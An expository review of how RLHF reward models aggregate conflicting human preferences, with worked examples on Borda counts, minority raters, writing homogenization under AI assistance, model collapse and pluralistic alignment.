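Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a quantity from an 18th-century voting rule:

Borda count of a = average, over the other answers b, of the probability that a random rater prefers a to b

The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. Roughly, fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the answers that win most often get the highest scores.

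With only two answers, the majority's choice always has the higher Borda count. With three, a compromise can win. Take the hundred people in distress, and suppose that:

- the 60 who want advice would rather be listened to than left alone;
- the 30 who want someone to listen would rather be left alone than advised;
- the 10 who want to be left alone would rather be listened to than advised.

Advice beats each of the other replies by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 60%. Listening gets 40% against advice and 90% against leaving the person alone, so its count is the average, 65%. The reward model scores listening highest, although only 30 people want it most and a majority prefers advice to either alternative.

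The highest-scoring reply also depends on which replies the developers choose to compare. If less than a quarter of the replies shown to raters left the person alone, instead of a third, advice would score highest.

### Weak majorities and strong minorities

A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users prefer other content by 1 unit of benefit, while 20% badly need the grant information and gain 10 units from it. Other content wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model prefers it. But the average benefit favors the grant information by

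0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

Inconsistent choices reveal a little about intensity, because people with weak preferences sometimes pick the answer they like less. If each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the high-income users pick the other content only 73% of the time, while the low-income users almost always pick the grant information. The other content still wins 58% of the pooled comparisons, because a strong preference makes a person's choices more consistent but doesn't give each choice more weight. With these numbers, the grant information has the higher average benefit if more than 9% of users need it, but it wins most comparisons only if more than 32% do.

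Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from pooled comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them. They also found that the reward model does rank answers by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Pooling is therefore fairly safe when disagreement is mostly noise, but not when some answers matter a great deal to particular people.

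Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. They describe the reward model as representing a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's comparisons. Their measure, *distortion*, is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit a model could achieve to the average benefit it actually achieves.

Suppose benefits range from 0 to 1, and people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. Now suppose 2.5% of people value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every comparison is then about 50/50, although the first answer has about 2.5 times the average benefit of any other. No method could identify that answer from one comparison per person. Under these assumptions, an ordinary reward model can do worse than this, but without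 a KL penalty its distortion is at most about 6.4.

With a KL penalty, the loss can be much larger, and it can fall on the majority. Suppose 97% of people value answer A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. If C appears in the comparisons about 150 times as often as A or B, the reward model scores A and B mostly by how often they beat C. B beats C 3.6% of the time and A beats C 3.2% of the time, so B gets the higher score. But A would beat B in 71% of direct comparisons, and its average value across everyone is more than six times B's. If the starting model almost never gives C and the penalty keeps it that way, tuning will favor B over A, even though only the 3% value B.

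### Exaggerated and false preferences

Developers could instead ask raters how much they care and give strong preferences more weight. This would help the low-income applicants, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Weighting by strength would also reward exaggeration. If the high-income users claimed that other content was worth 3 units to them instead of 1, that content would win again, by 2.4 to 2.

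Comparisons limit how much people can exaggerate, but the Borda count still gives them a reason to lie. In the distress example, the advice-seekers could falsely report that they would rather be left alone than listened to. If 11 of the 60 did so, listening's Borda count would fall to 59.5% and advice would win. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also defines a weaker standard, under which raters may gain a limited amount by lying.

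*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favorable conclusion under different assumptions. In this analysis, pooled training has the same average effect on each person as picking a random rater for every query and copying that rater's choice. If raters always choose the answer they prefer, nobody gains by lying, because misreporting a preference only makes the model more likely to give the answer that the rater likes less.

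The two results are compatible because they describe different ways of using the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues' model chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the scores imply. The Borda winner matters when developers search for the highest-scoring answer, as they do when tuning with a weak KL penalty. The incentive to lie therefore depends partly on how strongly developers optimize for the scores. Both results concern incentives and are not evidence that real raters lie.

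### How minority raters fare

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gave an early proof that a single reward model cannot fully serve groups with different preferences. They compared a model tuned with the pooled reward to one tuned for a particular group, and measured how much worse the first scored on that group's own reward. This gap is at least proportional to

ε × (1 − η)

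where η is the group's share of the raters and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. They call this an impossibility result, though it follows from a simple fact: an average of two different preferences matches neither. The guaranteed gap grows as a group gets smaller, but not by much once the group is already a minority. Shrinking its share from 20% to 2% raises 1 − η only from 0.8 to 0.98.

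Their experiments used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different tastes. They trained a reward model on mixtures of the two groups' choices and tested how often it predicted each group correctly. The last column below is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by group size.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
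| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Most of the minority's loss had already occurred at 2:1. At 10:1, the reward model was wrong about the minority more than half the time. Its weighted accuracy was still as high as with equal groups, so a developer who tested it on a random sample of raters would see no problem.

A minority can lose out even when its preferences don't conflict with the majority's. In a smaller experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues tuned GPT-2 to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% wanted positive reviews and did not care about length, while the other 20% wanted short reviews and did not care about tone. A short, positive review would have satisfied everyone, but the tuned model wrote long, positive ones.

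Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for similar harm among real people, using 2,387 raters' comparisons of chatbot responses. They estimated each rater's preferences from their choices and calculated how well different models would serve them. Pooled training left some people worse off than a model that chose between responses at random, and so did the model with the highest possible average benefit. Better aggregation alone would therefore not prevent this harm, because some people's preferences conflict with what benefits the population most. The calculation reduces responses to 15 features, so it may miss some of what people care about.

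### Twenty-five opinions on each answer

Many preference datasets contain too few opinions per answer to show how people disagree. According to Jiang and colleagues, about three raters per item is typical. Developers often settle disagreements by majority vote or averaging. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) warns that this can erase minority perspectives. If 20% of people prefer the grant information and three random raters vote, it wins a majority only about 10% of the time, so the minority's influence roughly halves before anyone fits a reward model.

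For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of responses to 50 open-ended prompts. These were 18,750 ratings of single responses on a five-point scale and 12,500 comparisons of two responses. Twenty-five people judged each response or pair, and they often disagreed about which response was better. The researchers compared the average judgments with scores from six reward models, four language model judges and 56 language models. For the 56 language models, the score was the probability the model gave to the response. All three kinds of score matched the average human judgments less closely when raters disagreed strongly or when the responses were of similar quality.

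Part of this drop is unavoidable. Suppose the true quality of responses has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and individual ratings of the same response have a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of 25 ratings then has a typical error of 0.2 points, and even a perfect scorer's correlation with these averages is only 0.93. Among responses of similar quality, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the perfect scorer's correlation falls to 0.71. Strong disagreement among raters also lowers the correlation because it makes the averages less certain. Since the test compares scores with average opinion, a reward model could get a perfect result and still serve people with atypical preferences badly.

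Some disagreement may not reflect preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no stable opinion. In its analysis of two datasets, removing the raters who answered equivalent questions least consistently reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters for disagreeing with the majority would instead remove people with minority views.

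A consistent rater may also interpret the question differently from other raters. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Clearer instructions would reduce that kind of disagreement but would not resolve a real conflict over what people want.

### Who the raters are

The people who rate answers may also differ from the people who use the model. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested whether a more representative group of raters would help. They used a lottery like those for citizens' assemblies to choose a panel of 145 from the 1,394 raters in PRISM. The panel matched the American adult population in age, gender, education, religion and three other respects. They tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the panel's comparisons and another on everyone's. GPT-5.2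 then judged the answers against 75 principles that a representative group of about 1,000 Americans had helped write. The panel's model won 61.8% of the time, although it was tuned on a tenth as many comparisons.

Representativeness may not have caused this improvement. Sana and colleagues also tuned a model on all the raters, weighting each by their chance of selection for the panel. On average, this gives the same training objective as drawing a panel, but the weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time. The panel's larger advantage could come from the particular 145 people drawn, or from training about 20 times on a small dataset instead of twice on a large one. The researchers retrained the panel's model for fewer steps and still found an advantage, which makes the second explanation less likely.

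Even a perfectly representative panel would still give an atypical preference few votes.

Using AI in place of human raters can introduce further errors. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, note that AI simulators predict some people's preferences less accurately than others', which can leave the people they predict badly poorly represented in the training data. Even efforts to serve minorities may tone down their most unusual views. For example, the method in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds reward models for particular countries but gives less weight to a country's preferences where they diverge from a global reward model's.

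In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared how seven open reward models scored answers to opinion surveys with how 60 American demographic groups answered them. The models had similar rankings of which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Their scores were closest to the answers of less educated people from the American South, and further from those of some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Prompts asking the models to favor a particular group did not overcome these differences.

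The method may explain some of this pattern. Elle converted each model's scores into shares of answers, so a model that scored every option about equally would resemble an evenly divided public. It would then match internally divided groups better than groups with strong shared views, even if it favored neither.

### Choosing models for a representative individual

Developers also use pooled comparisons to choose between finished models. *Inclusive Artificial Intelligence* (Arumugam, Dong and Van Roy, 2023) argues that this selects the wrong systems because it rewards answers suited to a representative individual who does not exist. The paper distinguishes "agglomerative" models, which give everyone the same best answer, from "inclusive" ones, whose answers vary in proportion to people's preferences.

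In their example, two-thirds of people prefer one answer and one-third prefer another. The inclusive model gives the answers in those proportions, and the agglomerative model always gives the more popular one. If raters see one answer from each model and choose at random when the answers are the same, the agglomerative model wins 56% of the time. Arumugam and colleagues proved that for any model, there is another that never varies its answer to a given prompt and wins at least as often on average.

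The paper proposes scoring a model by the probability it gives to the answer a rater chooses, relative to the other answer shown. The agglomerative model scores very badly because it gives no probability to an answer that a third of people prefer. The paper offers proofs and examples but no tests on real systems.

Choosing the agglomerative model is reasonable for a single reply, as with the people in distress. But Arumugam and colleagues consider users such as a writer who requests several drafts and keeps the best. With two drafts, the inclusive model gives 78% of people at least one they prefer, while the agglomerative model still satisfies 67%. This advantage doesn't show up when raters compare only one answer from each model.

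Public leaderboards can have the same weakness. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between two answers, fits one Bradley–Terry score to each model. Its top model may therefore benefit users less on average than a lower-ranked one. The ranking can also depend on which models are paired most often, and the site shows new and highly ranked models more than others.

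## Checking whether people who use the models become more alike

People's work can still vary when they use models that give similar answers, because they can edit a suggestion, reject it or combine it with their own ideas. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) gave people ideas from GPT-4o and asked them to write creative metaphors. They also told three models to write metaphors while role-playing people with the participants' backgrounds. The people's metaphors varied more than any model's.

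The best test randomly assigns people to do the same task with or without a model, then measures how alike different people's texts are within each group. Random assignment is needed because people who choose to use AI may already write differently from those who don't. The test has to compare different people's texts because a model can add variety to each text while making the texts more alike. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, stories combined an average of 3.45 genres without AI and 4.07 in the group that gave AI the largest share of the creative work. But the stories with more AI involvement relied more on popular genres, such as fantasy, and less on personal experience.

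### Early co-writing experiments

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. One group worked alone, another could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. They rated stories from the one-idea group 5.4% higher for novelty than stories by people working alone, and stories from the five-idea group 8.1% higher. The writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity gained the most.

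The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale, each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group was 0.87 points higher when writers had access to one idea and 0.72 points higher when they had access to five. Doshi and Hauser compare these increases with the 8.1-point range of scores among people working alone, but that range depends only on the two most extreme stories. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, put the one-idea effect at 0.56 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, a random story from the one-idea group scores higher than a random unaided story about 65% of the time.

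Liu and Shu found the same effect with three other embedding models, but it reversed when they applied a common correction that subtracts the average embedding and rescales what remains. They attribute the reversal to the rescaling, which magnifies the small differences that remain in the most typical stories. When they measured the stories' squared distances from their group's average without rescaling, they got the original result again.

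Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested whether the kind of model affects how similar people's essays become. They hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays it was used for. The average overlap between essays' main points was 0.1536 for essays written alone, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT increase, about 8%, was statistically significant.

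The text people typed themselves repeated phrases no more than before, so the increase came mainly from the text they accepted from InstructGPT. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers, though the experiment cannot separate the effects of preference tuning from those of supervised fine-tuning. It also covered only single sessions, which gave people little time to pick up the model's habits.

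The effect can be much larger when the model supplies the whole idea. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch analyzed ideas for a toy made with a brick and a fan, and found that 94% of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT overlapped with others. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, reports that none of the ideas from people who worked without ChatGPT overlapped, and describes the toy task as an extreme case.

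### Where the model enters the work

Dong and Yakura's 2026 experiment tested whether the loss depends on who supplies the idea. The 644 participants, about half of them native English speakers, wrote metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class, and a short explanation of each metaphor. One group worked alone, a second saw five AI-written metaphors before writing their own, and a third wrote a metaphor first and then received AI suggestions for the explanation only. The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the others in its group.

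| Writers | No AI | AI suggested metaphors | AI suggested explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

People's metaphors became significantly more alike when the AI suggested metaphors, but not when it suggested explanations. The second result was almost certain, because that group had written their metaphors before they saw the AI's suggestions. When Dong and Yakura measured the metaphors and explanations together, the writing of both AI groups was more uniform than that of people working alone. Help with wording can therefore leave ideas varied while making their expression more alike. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Sourati and colleagues' study of 880,000 texts also found that AI preserved the core content but made the writing more uniform.

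Without AI, non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers. With AI suggestions, this gap shrank from 0.024 to 0.006, but the change was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that non-native speakers lost more variety than native speakers.

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) let people use a chatbot more freely. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half of each group had access to GPT-5 Mini, and most of those people asked it for at least one complete draft. The drafts were very similar, and many stories began with "I woke up". After people revised the drafts and asked for changes, the final texts were much more varied, though still less varied on most measures than texts by people working alone.

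Jo and Raghavan also offered half the participants a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality. Among AI users, those rewarded for originality copied less of the AI's text and wrote more varied pitches. Their stories also tended to be more varied, but the difference was not statistically significant. Experiments that give people no reason to stand out may therefore overstate how alike their writing would become in a competition, and understate it when people only want to finish the task. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) likewise reports that variety falls as AI adoption rises, most steeply when users simply copy the output.

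People differ in how much they edit AI text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites evidence that students who enjoyed writing tended to build on AI text, while those who struggled more often adopted it wholesale. The people who benefit most from AI help may therefore also contribute most to the loss of variety.

One large experiment found the opposite effect. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024), more than 800 people read several creative uses for an object, such as a tire, and were each asked for a new one. Some saw only earlier participants' ideas, and others saw ideas from ChatGPT mixed in. When people saw many AI ideas, their own ideas became more varied, though not more creative.

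The different baseline may explain this. Doshi and Hauser compared AI users with people who saw no examples, while everyone in this experiment saw some. People who see only one another's ideas can converge without AI, and ideas from outside the group may interrupt that. Much like the employers in the hiring experiment with generated faces, the participants had not asked for the AI's ideas, so the result is weak evidence about people who ask a chatbot to do the work.

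### Whose style people move toward

Two groups can become more alike because both change or because mostly one does. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favorite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

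To see which group's writing had moved toward the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's AI-assisted texts with the other group's unassisted texts. AI suggestions brought Indians' writing closer to Americans' unassisted style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' writing closer to Indians' by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and the difference between them is uncertain with so few writers. The AI supplied 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans', which could explain some of the difference.

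The emails give clearer evidence of a change in style, because the email tasks did not involve anything specific to a culture. A classifier identified the writer's country 82.9% of the time when people wrote without suggestions, but only 60% when they wrote with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. Texts from the other tasks also lost detail. Unassisted accounts of the festival of Diwali mentioned worship and the goddess Laxmi, while assisted ones tended to describe sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

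This experiment also suggests that the model served Indian participants less well. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival, and its first suggestion for a celebrity never matched the one an Indian participant finally chose. Both groups wrote faster with suggestions, but Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted.

Research writing may be losing such differences too. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of authors' native languages in English research abstracts have weakened since language models came into use. They weakened further when a model rewrote the abstracts. This second result is an upper limit on the effect of ordinary use, because one model rewrote every abstract in full, whereas authors use such tools more selectively.

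### Field studies and the effect of text length

In August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservatives on Reddit had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives had not. Liu withdrew the finding three months later in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026), because the embedding model gave longer comments higher similarity scores regardless of their topic. When Liu cut the same 20,000 comments to 10 words, their average similarity was 0.904. At 150 words it was 0.968, a difference eight times the effect in the original paper.

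Conservatives' comments shrank from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. Their measured similarity therefore fell and then leveled off, which looked like a break from the earlier trend. Liu repeated the analysis on all 6,056,593 comments, using a better embedding model and comparing only comments of similar length. The change after ChatGPT's release was 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.48), so there was no clear effect.

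Liu and Shu found the same problem in 575,000 answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Length alone could explain why answers on two large technical sites seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT's release, by about 1.6 standard deviations. The answers had grown longer, and replacing each one with a random answer of about the same length produced an even larger increase in similarity.

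*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) did find an effect, and its design is stronger because it could compare countries with and without the same AI tool. The petition site Change.org launched a petition-writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before launching it in Australia. Access to the tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056, from 0.240. Raters judged the writing to be better, but the petitions did not attract more signatures or comments.

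Text length could also bias this result, because the tool made the typical petition 49% longer. Comparing countries doesn't remove the bias, since petitions grew longer only where people had the tool. Liu and Shu list the study among those exposed to this problem, and they could not verify that any of the 12 studies of change over time in their survey had adjusted similarity for length. Length can bias measured similarity up or down, depending on the embedding model, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than 0.056.

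The Change.org and Reddit results could both be right, because average similarity depends heavily on how many people use AI. Corpus and colleagues estimate that the tool wrote over half of the petitions where it was available. If it wrote exactly half, a quarter of random pairs would consist of two AI-written petitions. If only those pairs became more alike, they would have to be 0.22 more similar to raise the overall average by 0.056. On a site where AI wrote 10% of the texts, 1% of pairs would be affected, and the same change would raise the average by 0.002. Liu's result is therefore good evidence against a large change across the two forums, but not against a change among the people who used AI, whom the study could not identify.

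People can also become more alike by learning from AI. *AI and jobs* describes a study in which Riedl and Bogert followed 52,000 chess players who used AI analysis of their games. The players improved, but the variety of strategies across the platform fell as they adopted similar opening moves. Some of that loss may have come from players abandoning bad openings.

### Training on earlier outputs

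Narrow outputs could also spread from one model to the next, because developers train new models on text that earlier ones helped write. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), among others, warned that this could make models worse and less faithful to real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) uses the term *model collapse* for the gradual decline of models that train repeatedly on their own output, and attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

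Rare cases can disappear by chance, even if every model copies its training data perfectly. Suppose one of 100 original texts mentions an unusual custom. A model learns this 1% share and writes 100 new texts. The probability that none of them mentions the custom is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

If the next model trains only on the new texts, it will never mention the custom, and neither will any model after it. If the custom survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and more than 80% after ten. A larger sample protects this custom but not rarer ones, because a sample of 10,000 texts also has a 37% chance of missing something with a share of 1 in 10,000.

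An overall measure of variety would barely change as rare kinds of text disappeared. With 100 texts per round, the probability that two random texts are of different kinds falls by an average of only 1% each round, so it would take 69 rounds to halve. A test for this loss needs to track the rare kinds themselves.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models did not collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data instead of replacing it. In the example, suppose the first 100 new texts omit the custom but developers keep the original 100, one of which mentions it. The custom's share is then 0.5%, and a model trained on all 200 texts has a 39% chance of mentioning it at least once in its next 100 texts.

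Accumulation limits the loss but doesn't make synthetic data harmless. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data can still produce a worse model than using real data alone. The experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* drew random samples from each model and left human filtering of the output for later work. Text from real products may reflect a model's probabilities less faithfully. For example, if one option has a 99% probability and the other 1%, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would reduce the rarer one to about 0.01%. A sample of 100 would then miss it 99% of the time, instead of 37%.

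### Lasting changes in what people want

A few experiments tested people again after taking the AI away. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks over seven days, some of them with ChatGPT. Without it, the users' performance fell back to its original level, both on the last day and 30 days after the experiment, but their ideas remained more alike. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found that ideas stayed more alike after a model had taught people strategies for finding ideas, but not after a model had listed ideas for them.

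These results concern what people produce, which can change even if their preferences don't. A student may keep using a brainstorming method out of habit, and a writer may accept a suggestion because typing an alternative takes longer.

Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs that their participants' preferences had changed. Three of the 36 Indians who received AI suggestions chose sushi as their favorite food, while none of the 24 who received no suggestions did. But if three of the 60 had preferred sushi all along, random assignment would have put all three in the AI group about 21% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues consider the sample too small for a firm conclusion.

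A stronger test would record people's preferences, randomly give some of them a model to use for several months, and then have everyone choose without it. Studying atypical preferences would require the group without a model, because people who give unusual answers in one survey tend to give less unusual ones in the next. This is the same regression to the mean that Galton found in heights, and it would make some of these people seem to move toward the majority even if they had never used AI.

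## Deciding what fair representation requires

Experiments can show that a model leaves out some people's views, but not how often those views should appear or who should hear them. Researchers discuss these choices under the name *pluralistic alignment*, which aims to make AI systems serve people with different values instead of following one averaged set. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms, which make different demands on a model and can conflict.

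### Three forms of pluralism

Suppose that 70% of a population say adult children should house their ageing parents, 25% say the parents should stay in their own home with paid help, and 5% say the parents should move in with other people their own age.

*Overton pluralism* requires a model to present every reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Developers may rule out some answers on other grounds, such as safety. On the housing question, the model would describe all three arrangements.

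*Steerable pluralism* requires a model to take on a particular view faithfully when someone asks it to. If a woman writes that parents in her family always move in with the eldest child, and asks for help planning the move, the model should help her plan it without questioning whether the parents should move in.

*Distributional pluralism* requires a model to give each answer as often as a chosen population does. Over many conversations, the model would recommend the three arrangements 70%, 25% and 5% of the time.

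A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other two, as three invented models show:

| Model | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes all three arrangements every time, even to someone who wants help with one | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Recommends one arrangement at random in the proportions 70/25/5, whatever the user asks for | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Recommends taking the parents in, but adopts another view on request | Fails | Passes | Fails |

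Someone who asked the second model the question in ten separate conversations would have a 60% chance of never hearing about the third arrangement.

A better model could describe all three arrangements by default and adopt one on request, which would satisfy the first two tests. The Overton and distributional tests are harder to combine, because a reply that describes every view can't also recommend just one of them. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may not meet all three definitions, and recommend different forms for different uses. Distributional pluralism suits a model that stands in for survey respondents, but not a customer service assistant, which has to behave predictably. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) focuses on the distributional form and acknowledges that the others may be just as valuable elsewhere.

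Steering a model toward a group is harder than steering it toward a view, because members of a group can disagree. A user might ask what an Indian family would do, for example, when Indian families would do different things. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a range of answers may then be more faithful than a single one.

### Why losing minority views may be a wrong

One argument is that losing atypical preferences makes a service unequal. Sorensen and colleagues point out that if a model is tuned so firmly to one set of values that nobody can steer it toward others, it is of little use to people who don't share those values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls these values a "Silicon Valley default". In the housing example, most people get usable advice at once, while the 5% have to explain and defend their choice first, which puts them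 at a disadvantage whether or not the choice is a good one.

One argument for the majority answer is that it satisfies the most people, as constant advice did for the hundred people in distress. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that people often present training on average preferences as "democratic", and objects that it smooths over legitimate differences. The objection is stronger when the majority answer fails the same people every time. But atypical preferences needn't belong to one small group. If 5% of people hold an atypical preference on each of 20 unrelated questions, 64% hold at least one, so a model that always gives the majority answer would fail most of its users on at least one question.

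A second argument is about pressure to conform. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, points out that Claude talks with very many people at once, so nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to favor approaches that help people reason for themselves over those that lead to "a homogenization of views". This is mainly a precaution, because although AI suggestions made people's texts more alike in the co-writing experiments, there is little evidence so far that they change what people want.

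The loss may also harm people who don't hold the minority view. Some of the 70% might prefer a shared home for their parents if they heard of one, and Sorensen and colleagues cite research suggesting that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. This argument is about which ideas circulate, so it supports a different remedy from the argument about unequal service. A model could mention shared homes to everyone and still give poor advice to people who live in one, or it could help those people well when they asked but never mention the idea to anyone else.

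### Homogenization as a safety problem

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that AI safety research should treat the loss of diversity as a central concern. Rios-Sialer holds that homogenization harms minorities and "impoverishes everyone", because rare cases often carry the most information or have the largest consequences. In science, outliers can reveal hidden patterns, and a self-driving car's safety depends on how it handles unusual situations on the road. Many human experiences are rare in training data because institutions excluded the people who had them.

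Rios-Sialer also warns that, in the long term, if models keep offering too few alternatives, people may lose the ability to imagine others and gradually lose influence over their own culture. This is speculative. Rios-Sialer supports it partly by citing social networks, whose recommendations have fostered echo chambers and, in some cases, violence. Echo chambers don't fit the comparison well, since they depend on different groups seeing different things.

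The paper's definition of homogenization draws on queer theory, which studies how some ways of living come to seem normal and others deviant. People first choose the features that matter to them and score each output from 0 to 1 on each feature. The norm for a prompt is the model's average score on every feature. An output's *deviance* is its distance from that norm. With n features and a score of αᵢ on feature i,

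deviance = √[(1/n) × Σ (αᵢ − average αᵢ)²]

A model homogenizes its outputs when their average deviance (distance from the norm) and the variance of that deviance fall toward zero, or when a few features displace the rest. For example, give a reply a score of 1 if it recommends taking the parents in and 0 if it doesn't. If 70% of replies recommend it, the norm is the average score, 0.7. Those replies have a deviance of 0.3 and the others 0.7, so the average deviance is 0.42. If 95% of replies recommend it, the average deviance falls to 0.095.

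Rios-Sialer asked an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for very short love stories about a nurse and collected 201 stories in each condition. Three other models judged whether the nurse was male or female and whether the couple was of the same sex. With no further instruction, the average scores were 0.73 for a female nurse, 0.02 for a male nurse and 0 for a same-sex couple. When Rios-Sialer supplied the opening words "At the altar, the nurse and his partner", the score for a same-sex couple rose to 0.20. With "her partner", it was below 0.01. The model evidently associated male nurses with same-sex relationships. Even after "his partner", the model sometimes made the nurse a separate female character.

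"Not all homogenization is bad", Rios-Sialer notes, because developers rightly want every output to score near zero on features such as toxicity. Under the framework, the affected communities choose the features and so decide which differences count.

Like other measures of variety, deviance does not show whose preferences the outputs match. It is measured from the model's own average, so a model that always recommends the same arrangement has zero deviance, whether 5% or 70% of people favor that arrangement.

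### Right answers and harmful views

Some questions need an accurate answer more than a range of views. Whether old people fall less often when they live with their children is a matter of evidence, even if the public is divided on it. Overton pluralism allows for this by separating correct answers from reasonable ones. But a popular mistake could still count as reasonable, because wide agreement is enough. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false balance and suggest that models indicate how much support each answer has. Distributional pluralism has a worse problem, since a model that matched the public would repeat its misconceptions in proportion to how common they are.

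In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) reject human preferences as the main training target. They want developers to train models to a "floor" that no preference can override. Their goal is competence, with accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limiting how a model may pursue it. They argue that human approval is a poor guide to any of these because people tend to reward agreement more than correction.

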